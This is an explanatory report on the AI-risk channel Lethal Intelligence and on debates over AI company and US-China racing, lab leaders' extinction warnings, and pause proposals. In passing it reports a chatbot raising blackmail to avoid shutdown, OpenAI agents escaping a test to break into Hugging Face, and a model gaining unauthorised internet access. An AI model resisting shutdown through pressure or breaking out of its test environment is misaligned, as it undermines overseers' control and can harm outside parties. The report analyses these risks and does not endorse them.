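# Lethal Intelligence on the AI race between companies and countries

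## What Lethal Intelligence is and what it has published

Lethal Intelligence is a YouTube channel and website, LethalIntelligence.ai, about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence poses to human life. Its main work is the Lethal Intelligence Guide, an animated video that introduces newcomers to the subject. *Media channels* (2026), an AISafety.com directory last updated on 11 March 2026, describes the channel as raising awareness of the lethal dangers of AGI through explainer videos and podcasts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

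Everything below about the channel comes second-hand, from that directory and two podcasters' show notes. None of it comes from a script, a website post or an interview with the maker. This report therefore attributes the arguments about competition, lab leaders' warnings and a pause to the people who make them, and leaves open Lethal Intelligence's own position on all three.

### How others describe it

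The earliest description of Lethal Intelligence comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira describes himself as a startup founder and software engineer who has spent twenty years reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In this circle, "doom" means human extinction through AI, and a "doomer" is someone who expects it. Shapira's notes of 1 October 2024, which appear in My Podcast Data's episode listing *Doom Debates*, list LethalIntelligence.ai under "Best Doomer Arguments" as a directory of people who are good at explaining doom. The notes also list the best arguments against doom, including those of the economist Robin Hanson.

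On 18 December 2024, in the notes to a debate with Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, Shapira called the Guide the ultimate animated video introduction to "x-risk", meaning existential risk. On 4 November, Shapira had released a fifteen-minute spoken introduction to the same subject and pointed listeners to five other resources without mentioning the Guide. This is weak evidence that the Guide was released in late 2024, since Shapira may have come across it well after its release.

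John Sherman, a former investigative journalist with a Peabody Award, was promoting the channel at about the same time on *For Humanity*, a podcast about extinction from AI. The notes on Play Podcasts for his episode of 25 November 2024 with Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, link to the Lethal Intelligence website and to a second YouTube channel for clips. In most of his notes from 19 December 2024 to 22 April 2025, Sherman calls Lethal Intelligence "our partner channel". The notes don't explain the partnership, which could mean anything from shared work to an exchange of links. The mention disappears from May 2025, along with the links beside it to *Doom Debates* and two protest groups. Sherman had just taken a job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Removing old links would explain the change at least as well as a falling-out.

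Shapira kept recommending the Guide. The notes for Metacast's *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*, from about the spring of 2025, direct listeners to the Lethal Intelligence channel for "the ultimate introduction to AI x-risk". Shapira uses the same words on the undated page for *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*.

These descriptions show that two committed campaigners, Shapira and Sherman, thought the Guide was a good place for a beginner to start. Their praise is little evidence of its accuracy, because "ultimate" is an ally's promotion and neither of them summarizes what the video argues. None of the descriptions includes the maker's name, the Guide's length or its number of viewers.

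The other links in the hosts' notes do not establish the channel's politics either. Shapira's notes also link to PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for governments to pause the development of superintelligent AI. Sherman's notes link to both PauseAI and Stop AI, whose leaders accepted repeated arrest for barricading OpenAI's office. Shapira's notes of 4 October 2024 state that the host belongs to PauseAI and has no part in Stop AI. These links reflect the hosts' own causes, so a recommendation of Lethal Intelligence a few lines above a link to PauseAI does not show that the channel supports a pause.

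### The claim underneath

Introductions to AI as an existential risk rely on a few terms that people use loosely, especially AGI. *RA x ControlAI video*, the script of an explainer by the animation channel Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI, counts a system as AGI if it can do whatever a human could do on a computer. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in human extinction, describes the leading AI companies' goal more broadly, as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling a social occasion. AGI here means AI that can do "most intellectual work", which is a lower bar than either. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only be using different definitions.

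In this report, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older primer, defines it as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined existential risk in a 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all the potential of the human species. That definition covers extinction, but also an outcome that the word "lethal" leaves out, in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them.

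Alignment, finally, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

The central claim is that AI may become far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align it. People now keep AI in check by looking at what a system does and retraining it or switching it off when it goes wrong. That works only as long as they can understand the system's work. A system that understands more than its overseers could get bad work past them, and it would have a reason to if its aims differed from theirs. Once AI reaches that point, according to *RA x ControlAI video*, the problem becomes much harder and nobody knows how to solve it.

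Speed matters because AI might become able to escape human control in some year *C*, before the year *A* in which researchers learn to align such systems. A company that hurries because a rival is close behind makes *C* earlier. If hurrying doesn't also make *A* earlier, the dangerous period between the two grows by the time the company saved, even if everyone in the race means well. People who accept the claim therefore treat competition as a hazard in itself, apart from anything a particular company does badly.

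This reasoning has a weakness, because alignment researchers may need the newest models for their experiments. If so, faster progress also moves *A* earlier, and the effect depends on which of the two dates moves more. Similarly, a slowdown helps only if someone uses the extra time to work on alignment.

Advocates differ widely in how sure they are of a bad outcome. According to *Media channels*, MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The Rational Animations script is milder, treating the bad outcome as avoidable but arguing that people must act to prevent it.

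Critics get off at various points, and the debate between Shapira and Richard Hanania, a political commentator who doubts the doom arguments, is a handy map of them. Its chapters run through grounds for doubt such as these:

- extra intelligence brings diminishing returns
- alignment will turn out to be relatively trivial
- an AI will seek power only if somebody programs it to
- a superintelligent AI would negotiate with humans
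- several superintelligent AIs would hold one another in check

The first two affect the dates. If intelligence runs into diminishing returns, *C* is far off and may never come. If alignment is easy, *A* comes early and a race does little harm. The last is the most awkward for anyone who worries about competition, because it implies that many companies with many AIs would be safer than one company with one. That holds only if the rival AIs restrain each other in ways that also protect people, which is a further assumption. Hanania does not claim to have refuted the arguments. In a post that Shapira quotes, Hanania finds them "somewhat compelling", has always felt by instinct that they are wrong, and allows that motivated reasoning may explain the feeling.

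The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports a broader objection. According to the article, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The article cites no survey to support "most". The point about existing technology only partly addresses the claim, which concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The point about complexity is stronger, because an AI far better than people at intellectual work might still be far from able to defeat them.

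### Among the AI-risk videos of 2025 and 2026

*Media channels* lists Lethal Intelligence with Rational Animations, the stick-figure explainers of Siliconversations, Drew Spartz's short documentaries on *Species*, and Robert Miles, whom the directory ranks as the most popular teacher of AI safety on YouTube. The Inquirer reports that wealthy donors to AI safety spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on persuading elite institutions. Funding online video to reach a mass audience is a newer strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects since it launched an accelerator for them in 2025, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.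 The Inquirer's article does not mention Lethal Intelligence, and none of the descriptions above connects the channel to any of these funders.

Audience figures vary widely. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single video that it paid another YouTube creator to make drew 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored reached 1.8 million. Some channels devoted to the subject have built their own audiences. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports more than 10 million views for *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first video on its channel *AI in Context*, and more than 3 million for another. The known promotion of Lethal Intelligence came from much smaller outlets. Sherman's notes to the Leahy episode, for example, record 3,893 views. It is not known how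 many people have watched the Guide.

One of Spartz's videos on *Species* shows how a more frightening title can attract viewers. It covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to keep running. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The new title had some basis, but a creator who picks titles this way will tend to lead with the most frightening thing in a study, even if the study was mainly about something else. Viewers of any channel in this genre would do well to look up the original study.

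The campaign's opponents include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Another is Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both men work to protect the industry from regulation or criticism, which is a reason to be cautious about their explanations. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complains instead that the money behind both camps has polarized policymakers while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

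People in the movement disagree about whether to talk about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Philip Trippenbach, Seismic's strategy director, went on *For Humanity* in March 2026 to discuss whether "this isn't fair" might move people more than "we're all going to die". But Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, says that strangers in bars, airports and Ubers ask to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die". His evidence is anecdotal and comes from people already talking to an AI researcher. It also measures interest rather than worry, and a person can find extinction gripping but still worry more about work.

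In autumn 2024, the notes for Sherman's own podcast described it as a show solely about the threat of human extinction. By early 2026 it also had episodes on a woman's relationship with ChatGPT, and on data centers and lost jobs as ways of reaching the public. Judging by its name and its March 2026 entry in AISafety.com's directory, Lethal Intelligence still put the danger of death first.

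## Competition between AI companies, and their leaders' warnings

Lethal Intelligence comes closest to taking a position on company competition in The AI Risk Network's podcast *Warning Shots*. Michael Zafiris appears on it under the Lethal Intelligence name, with Sherman and Shapira, the two campaigners who promoted the Guide. The three were recording together every week by November 2025, so a falling-out is unlikely to explain the missing links in Sherman's notes.

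Around the start of June 2026, they discussed Anthropic's latest funding round, which raised roughly $65 billion and valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. Shapira thought the valuation might even be low. Zafiris argued that such a high valuation pushes a company to release models sooner and put off safety until after the next milestone. Sherman drew a comparison with motor racing, where a caution flag makes every driver slow down at once, but none of them could name anyone who would make AI companies do the same. The show notes paraphrase what Zafiris said on a shared program, so they are good evidence of his views but weaker evidence of what the channel's own videos contain.

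Company leaders discussed on the show include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to The AI Risk Network's *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They’re Still Racing* (2026), both men said at Davos in January that they would be willing to slow down or pause, but only if everyone else did too. The notes quote neither man, so it is unclear how firm the offer was or who counts as "everyone". The notes are even less precise about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In one episode's title he calls AGI "biblical", but in the text below it he calls the risk from AI "biblically far away".

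### Why a worried company might still hurry

The reasoning behind Zafiris's complaint starts with the rewards of being first. The company with the most capable model attracts customers and investment that would otherwise go to a rival. Safety work takes time that the company could spend selling the model or training the next one. No company can be sure that its rivals will spend the same time on safety, so waiting may let them take the lead.

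The middle step is weaker than it looks because some safety work helps sales. For example, customers will pay more for a coding agent that does what they meant. Competition is likely to reduce most the safety work that customers can't see, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

An invented example shows the limits of the argument. Two labs compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If only one is fast, it wins the whole prize. Otherwise they split it equally. Each lab loses *L* if there is a catastrophe, which has a probability of 1% if both labs are careful, 5% if one is fast and 8% if both are. A lab's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus the probability of catastrophe times *L*, so two careful labs expect 50 − 0.01*L* each. The table gives one lab's expected payoff.

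| *L* | Both careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 50 | −50 | −30 |
| 1,500 | 35 | 25 | −75 | −70 |
| 3,000 | 20 | −50 | −150 | −190 |

At *L* = 1,000, each lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It expects 50 instead of 40 if the rival is careful, and −30 instead of −50 if the rival goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and expect −30, although each could have had 40 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to be careful does not help here, because each lab gains by breaking it.

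At 1,500, each lab does best by matching the other, and it prefers that both be careful. With these numbers, it should go fast only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

If the loss from a disaster is 3,000, a lab does better to be careful even when its rival is fast. Going fast too would add three percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 90, to win back a prize of 50.

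That last row is hard to explain with the usual account of the race, in which competition forces everyone to take part. Competition is not a sufficient reason to risk a loss as large as human extinction, so a leader who believes the danger is extreme and races anyway must have some further reason.

One candidate is the belief that a rival would be more reckless. If *L* is still 3,000 but a lab thinks that letting its fast rival win alone would carry a 10% risk instead of 5%, staying careful has an expected payoff of −300 and joining the race has one of −190, so the lab joins. If each lab thinks this of the other, both race, and both may be sincere.

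Another is the belief that one lab's choice makes no difference to the danger. People who believe this leave *L* out of the comparison and consider only the prize. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger described this attitude as "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He also listed motives that have little to do with rivals, such as wanting to make tons of money or wanting AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. People with the second motive would put a much lower figure on *L* than the rest of us.

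Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the companies in the top row of the table. But if Amodei and Hassabis meant what they reportedly said at Davos, their labs belong in the middle row, because a lab in a true prisoner's dilemma would go fast even if everyone else slowed down. An agreement between labs in the middle row needs a way to check that everyone is complying, and one between labs in the top row also needs a penalty for cheating.

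The example also includes only the labs' own losses. People outside the labs would suffer most of the harm from a real catastrophe, and a lab can leave that harm out of its calculations.

### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman made his most quoted remark on the subject in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In a short version, he predicts that AI will probably end the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* gives a longer version, in which the companies are "created with serious machine learning". Altman got a laugh with a similar joke about turning out great students before AI kills everyone, and jokes like these are poor evidence of what he expected to happen.

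A post on Altman's blog in the same year is better evidence. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People usually stop quoting there. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a longer extract. In it Altman adds that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. So he was ranking the threats by how much they could destroy.

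In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI* counts more than 350 executives and engineers among the signatories. The statement doesn't estimate the risk, mention competition, or commit the signatories to any action. An open letter two months earlier was blunter and warned of an "out-of-control race". Elon Musk signed that letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). He went on to found an AI company, xAI, and two of his co-founders signed the May statement.

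The percentages that leaders give are easy to misquote because they refer to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sets Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% beside an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. But Musk's estimate at a Saudi summit in 2024 was of a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", and Amodei's was of things going "really, really badly". *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes a more careful estimate that Amodei gave in October 2023, of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These outcomes include catastrophes that some people would survive, so neither man's number is an estimate of extinction.

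By July 2026, Altman was talking about pacing AI development. He told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", Axios reported. On a podcast, he said that companies might have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Both remarks leave room for development to continue at a slower pace. He did not say on the podcast that OpenAI lacked a way to control its models.

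Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came much closer to saying that. In "An Alien Mind", an essay of 6 September 2026, he wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his central judgment that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This judgment concerns only scaling at maximum speed, and "for much longer" leaves some time for that to continue. It also applies to OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay and promoted it as a leap toward AGI.

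Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after the essay. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Coxon, then 27, had spent three years building AI models, partly at OpenAI. In a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also accused the two of being preoccupied with beating each other.

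Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The two agreed about what AI researchers fear but not about Anthropic's conduct, though many people read the reply as a full endorsement. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Their dates also differ. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying "by the end of the decade", which is several years sooner than the headline suggests.

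### What the warnings are evidence of

Campaigners mostly quote these people to show that the danger is real. Their statements are some evidence of it, since people inside the labs see models before the public does. Pachocki's judgment deserves more weight than most, because a chief scientist gains little by announcing that his own company's safety methods are inadequate. The percentages deserve less weight, because nobody has calculated them from past cases, and Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

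In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This may be because they know more, but Anthropic's founders started the company because they were already worried about AI, so many of its senior employees would be worried whatever its models turned out to be like.

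Critics also use these warnings to accuse the companies of bad faith. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, says employees of an American company are openly saying that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

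Zafiris made a related accusation against OpenAI on *Warning Shots* in April. According to the notes, OpenAI was behind a child-safety coalition that lobbied California parents' groups to accept weaker protections. Zafiris compared this to a tobacco company funding a campaign against youth smoking. OpenAI tells its critics that it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded in September that the policy did not exist yet.

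If these accounts are right, they damage the companies' credibility as advocates of regulation, but the warnings could still be true. Campaigners who rely on Altman's testimony while calling him insincere need evidence of the danger that doesn't come from him.

A kinder reading is that the companies feel trapped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told reporters in February 2026 that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm". According to Fortune (2026), he thinks none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove the chief executive. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar view in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which blamed "intense competitive pressure". Still, OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents escaped a test and broke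 into the AI platform Hugging Face, so a leading lab can stop by itself for at least a short time.

A company trapped by competition and an insincere one would both keep releasing models, so a launch like Astra's isn't evidence of either. Their attitude to binding rules is a better test, because a company that would slow down if its rivals had to should welcome a law that makes them. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It helped shape the petition's wording but fought the audit proposals, and its opposition to the audits is stronger evidence because they would bind the company, unlike the petition. Repeated opposition to binding rules would be strong evidence of insincerity, though an objection to one badly drafted bill would prove little either way.

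### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think the leaders' talk of extinction is simply good for business. They argue that it makes AI products seem powerful, which attracts investors, and that fear of future models draws attention away from the harm present ones do. Some also argue that frightened lawmakers may require testing and paperwork that only the largest companies can afford, leaving the companies that raised the alarm with fewer new competitors. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is among the most outspoken proponents of this view.

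The timing of Hubinger's post made it easy to criticize. In September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a planned first sale of shares to the public, which Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion, and some readers thought the post was a deliberate attempt to frighten people.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a more specific complaint. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. She also argues that talk of machines "going rogue" lets OpenAI avoid blame and makes its models look impressive. Her argument is better than the general one because she can name the failure that the frightening story hides. But it applies to one incident, and poor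 engineering at a lab with very capable models is still a cause for concern.

The main reply to the charge that these warnings are a publicity stunt is that the fears predate the companies. Krueger, who has worked in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, told the Canadian committee that the concerns go back decades and that the charge is "demonstrably false". He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly scared and would like somebody to step in and defuse the race.

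The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the same point about Altman, who published his blog post on the greatest threat to humanity most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded. Amodei's record also fits. In 2017, about four years before Anthropic existed, he said he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He was already working at OpenAI, so he was not a disinterested outsider.

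Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, from late 2024, quotes mainly the heads of the biggest technology companies, and most of them play the danger down. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023, Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. Lovely argues that if talk of extinction sold AI, these men would be talking about it constantly. The argument is persuasive for Meta and Nvidia, which already had enormous businesses and little wish for new regulators, but it is weaker for a young laboratory that needs billions of dollars before it has much to sell.

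Altman's appearance before Congress in May 2023 counts against the regulatory version of the objection. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their website that he listed other dangers, beginning with privacy, but left out the threat to human existence, in the same month that he signed the extinction statement. Someone trying to frighten lawmakers into protecting large companies would hardly have omitted it.

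Neither side explains everything. Marketing doesn't easily explain why people with nothing to sell give similar estimates. Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, guessed 15% in 2023 and called herself an optimist. Coxon's resignation doesn't seem like marketing either, since he accused both of his employers of gambling with people's lives.

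Lovely and Krueger show that the fear was probably sincere at first, but not that it is correct. The fear's age also doesn't explain why the emphasis keeps changing. Altman said in late 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in his September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence, the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Lovely suspects that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators caused the shift, but concedes that Altman's views may really have changed.

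The larger gap is the lack of an explanation for why people with this fear founded companies to build what they feared. The belief that a rival would be more reckless could explain it, as in the two-lab example. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right that some third developer is more reckless, but they cannot both be right about each other. Coxon, who had worked at both, thought neither was acting responsibly.

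## Competition between countries, and calls to pause or halt AI

Zafiris made Lethal Intelligence's clearest remark about the United States and China on *Warning Shots* in April 2026. A White House official had just confirmed that China was copying American models by "distillation", which means using thousands of fake accounts to question a model and training a cheaper one on its answers. The AI Risk Network quotes Zafiris as saying that once AI systems can improve themselves, "the difference between American, Chinese, open source" won't matter, because "uncontrolled intelligence doesn't care about passwords".

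It is harder to tell whether he wants a pause. In the same episode all three hosts backed "friction" on new data centers, though they doubted how a national ban would work. Zafiris himself argued that people who live near data centers bear the burden on electricity, water and land while others take the profits, which would be a reason for friction even if AI were perfectly safe. In May the hosts discussed Senator Bernie Sanders bringing two Chinese scientists to an event in Washington to argue for cooperation on AI safety. Zafiris called the political row that followed a "fog machine obscuring the bigger fire". Neither remark is a call to pause or halt AI, and the show's notes don't credit him with one. In January the show asked its listeners whether AI development should pause even if others refuse, but The AI Risk Network records no answer from him. Details of who should stop, what they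 should stop and for how long have to come from other people's proposals.

### Why a country might race

People who want the United States to race assume that somebody will build AGI whatever the US government does. They argue that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China will build it first, and its government may then be able to dominate every other country. Strategists call a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of racing would rather a democracy had it than an authoritarian state. They also doubt that an American pause would make anyone safer, since less careful developers would build the same dangerous system a little later.

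Some people who want more caution accept much of this. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* considers what would happen if the whole American industry routinely delayed releases, as Anthropic did when it kept a model off the market for weeks. A commentator named Harris concludes that the government can be as careful as the dangers warrant only if China is unlikely to exploit the delay, for example by building better cyberweapons. He sees two ways to make that unlikely. One is an enforceable, verifiable treaty. The other is to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI, which would mean threatening or sabotaging a nuclear power.

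Opponents of racing reply that a country can't use a system it can't control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, starts from the premise that superintelligence built anywhere on Earth threatens people everywhere. If so, beating China would help only by giving American researchers more time to solve alignment, and the speaker thinks racing ahead would give them just a couple of months.

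Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, makes a broader case that doesn't assume nobody could control the winning system. Dung argues that racing leaves safety researchers less time for useful work and adds to the danger of nuclear war, because a government that expects its rival to gain total superiority has a reason to strike first. Dung also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Even if it would, the main reason to race is to stop an adversary from getting that advantage, and an agreement that nobody builds AGI would do that too. This last step is the weakest because it works only if the agreement holds, which supporters of racing doubt.

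### Control, leads and inspections

Some made-up numbers show how much of this dispute turns on control. Suppose that if the United States goes slowly, there is a 10% chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If the builder does keep control, the United States and China are equally likely to have been first. Racing raises the chance of lost control to 15%, and it raises America's chance of having been first, given that somebody keeps control, to 80%. Count an American win as 1, a Chinese win as 0 and a loss of control as −*D*. Then:

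- going slowly is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1*D*, or 0.45 − 0.1*D*
- racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15*D*, or 0.68 − 0.15*D*

Racing is the better choice for the United States if *D* is below 4.6. Someone who takes loss of control to mean extinction will probably put *D* far higher. But someone who thinks life under Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction will put *D* lower, and can favor racing without denying the danger.

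The result changes if today's methods almost never keep control. If the chance of losing control is 90% for a slow America and 95% for a racing one, going slowly is worth 0.05 − 0.9*D* and racing is worth 0.04 − 0.95*D*, so racing is worse even if *D* is zero. Racing halves the already small chance that either country wins. This calculation illustrates Zafiris's point about American and Chinese AI, and its conclusion depends entirely on his being right that nobody would control the system.

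A lead that doesn't last also weakens the case for racing. In the first version of the example, if racing raises America's chance of being first from 50% to just 55%, racing is worthwhile only when *D* is below 0.35.

There is some evidence that AI leads erode as others gain access to the leader's models and hardware. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to about forty large companies, but members of a Discord group guessed its web address and used it for weeks. Shapira said on *Warning Shots* that China had surely been running it too, which is a reasonable guess. In March the hosts had covered a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware past American export controls, in which a Chinese billionaire used a hairdryer to remove the stickers from the racks. If Chinese labs learn a good deal by copying, faster progress at an American lab gives them a better model to copy, and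 an American pause would slow the progress they make that way. A pause wouldn't slow any research that Chinese labs do themselves, and nobody has a reliable public figure for how much of their progress comes from each source.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that even a short lead could become permanent. On a later episode, Shapira said the labs want to leave an AI improving itself overnight and find it years ahead in the morning. A country that got there three months early might never be caught, but it would also have almost no time to check what it had built. Such rapid self-improvement would make the lead more valuable and the system harder to control.

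Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, dismissed as "complete BS" the argument that China would keep going if America slowed down and that America must therefore run as fast as possible. He was speaking on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, in the episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He may be right, but the United States has never slowed down to find out, and a government is unlikely to risk its security on one man's view of what China would do. With an agreement that each side could check, it wouldn't have to.

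A halt to training frontier models would be much easier to verify than a halt to research. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips in buildings that use as much power as a town, and inspectors can count chips and visit buildings. Research on a better training method may start with a few people and a modest computer. Each improvement lets developers do more with the chips they are still allowed, so a limit on computing power would have to fall over time.

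The smuggling case is a poor guide to how inspections would work under a treaty, although it does make chip tracking look difficult. China has no reason to help enforce American export controls, because they exist to hold it back. A treaty that restrained both countries would at least give each a reason to catch the other cheating.

### Stops by companies

"Pause" can refer to very different things. The table compares an example of each of four kinds.

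| Kind of stop | Who stops | What stops | Until when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Companies agree on limits (OpenAI's proposal) | Labs that join | Models beyond an agreed level of ability | The lab shows adequate safeguards | Left to the labs' agreement |
| One country bans it (Sanders and Casar's bill) | Developers under US law | Superintelligence and listed "precursors" | No end date | The US government |
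| Treaty-backed pause (MIRI's proposal) | Countries that join, led by the US and China | Large-scale training and dangerous research | Development can go on without the risks | Governments that check on one another |

The first kind has happened several times in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work over the summer after its agents compromised Hugging Face. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

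These pauses are good evidence that a leading lab can stop expensive work when it finds a particular fault, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a general danger, such as the lack of any known way to align superintelligence. A company can repair an internet connection in eleven days and go back to work, but nobody knows how long alignment will take. A lab that paused alone until alignment was solved might wait years while its rivals carried on. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

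Anthropic's delay is closer to a real test, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. At Davos, Amodei had reportedly been willing to slow down only if everyone else did. This time he slowed down first, though only slightly, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

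Within days, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modeled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The small effect isn't surprising, since other labs keep working and Anthropic's own researchers can prepare for January. The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and the forecasters may be inclined to find this delay inadequate because they want a far longer slowdown. But even if the true effect is five times larger, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about two weeks.

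The estimate covers when AI could become dangerous, but not when researchers will be able to align it. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to find a better way of supervising models, and other labs adopt it, the gap between those dates could shrink by much more than three days. If they find nothing, the delay will have done very little.

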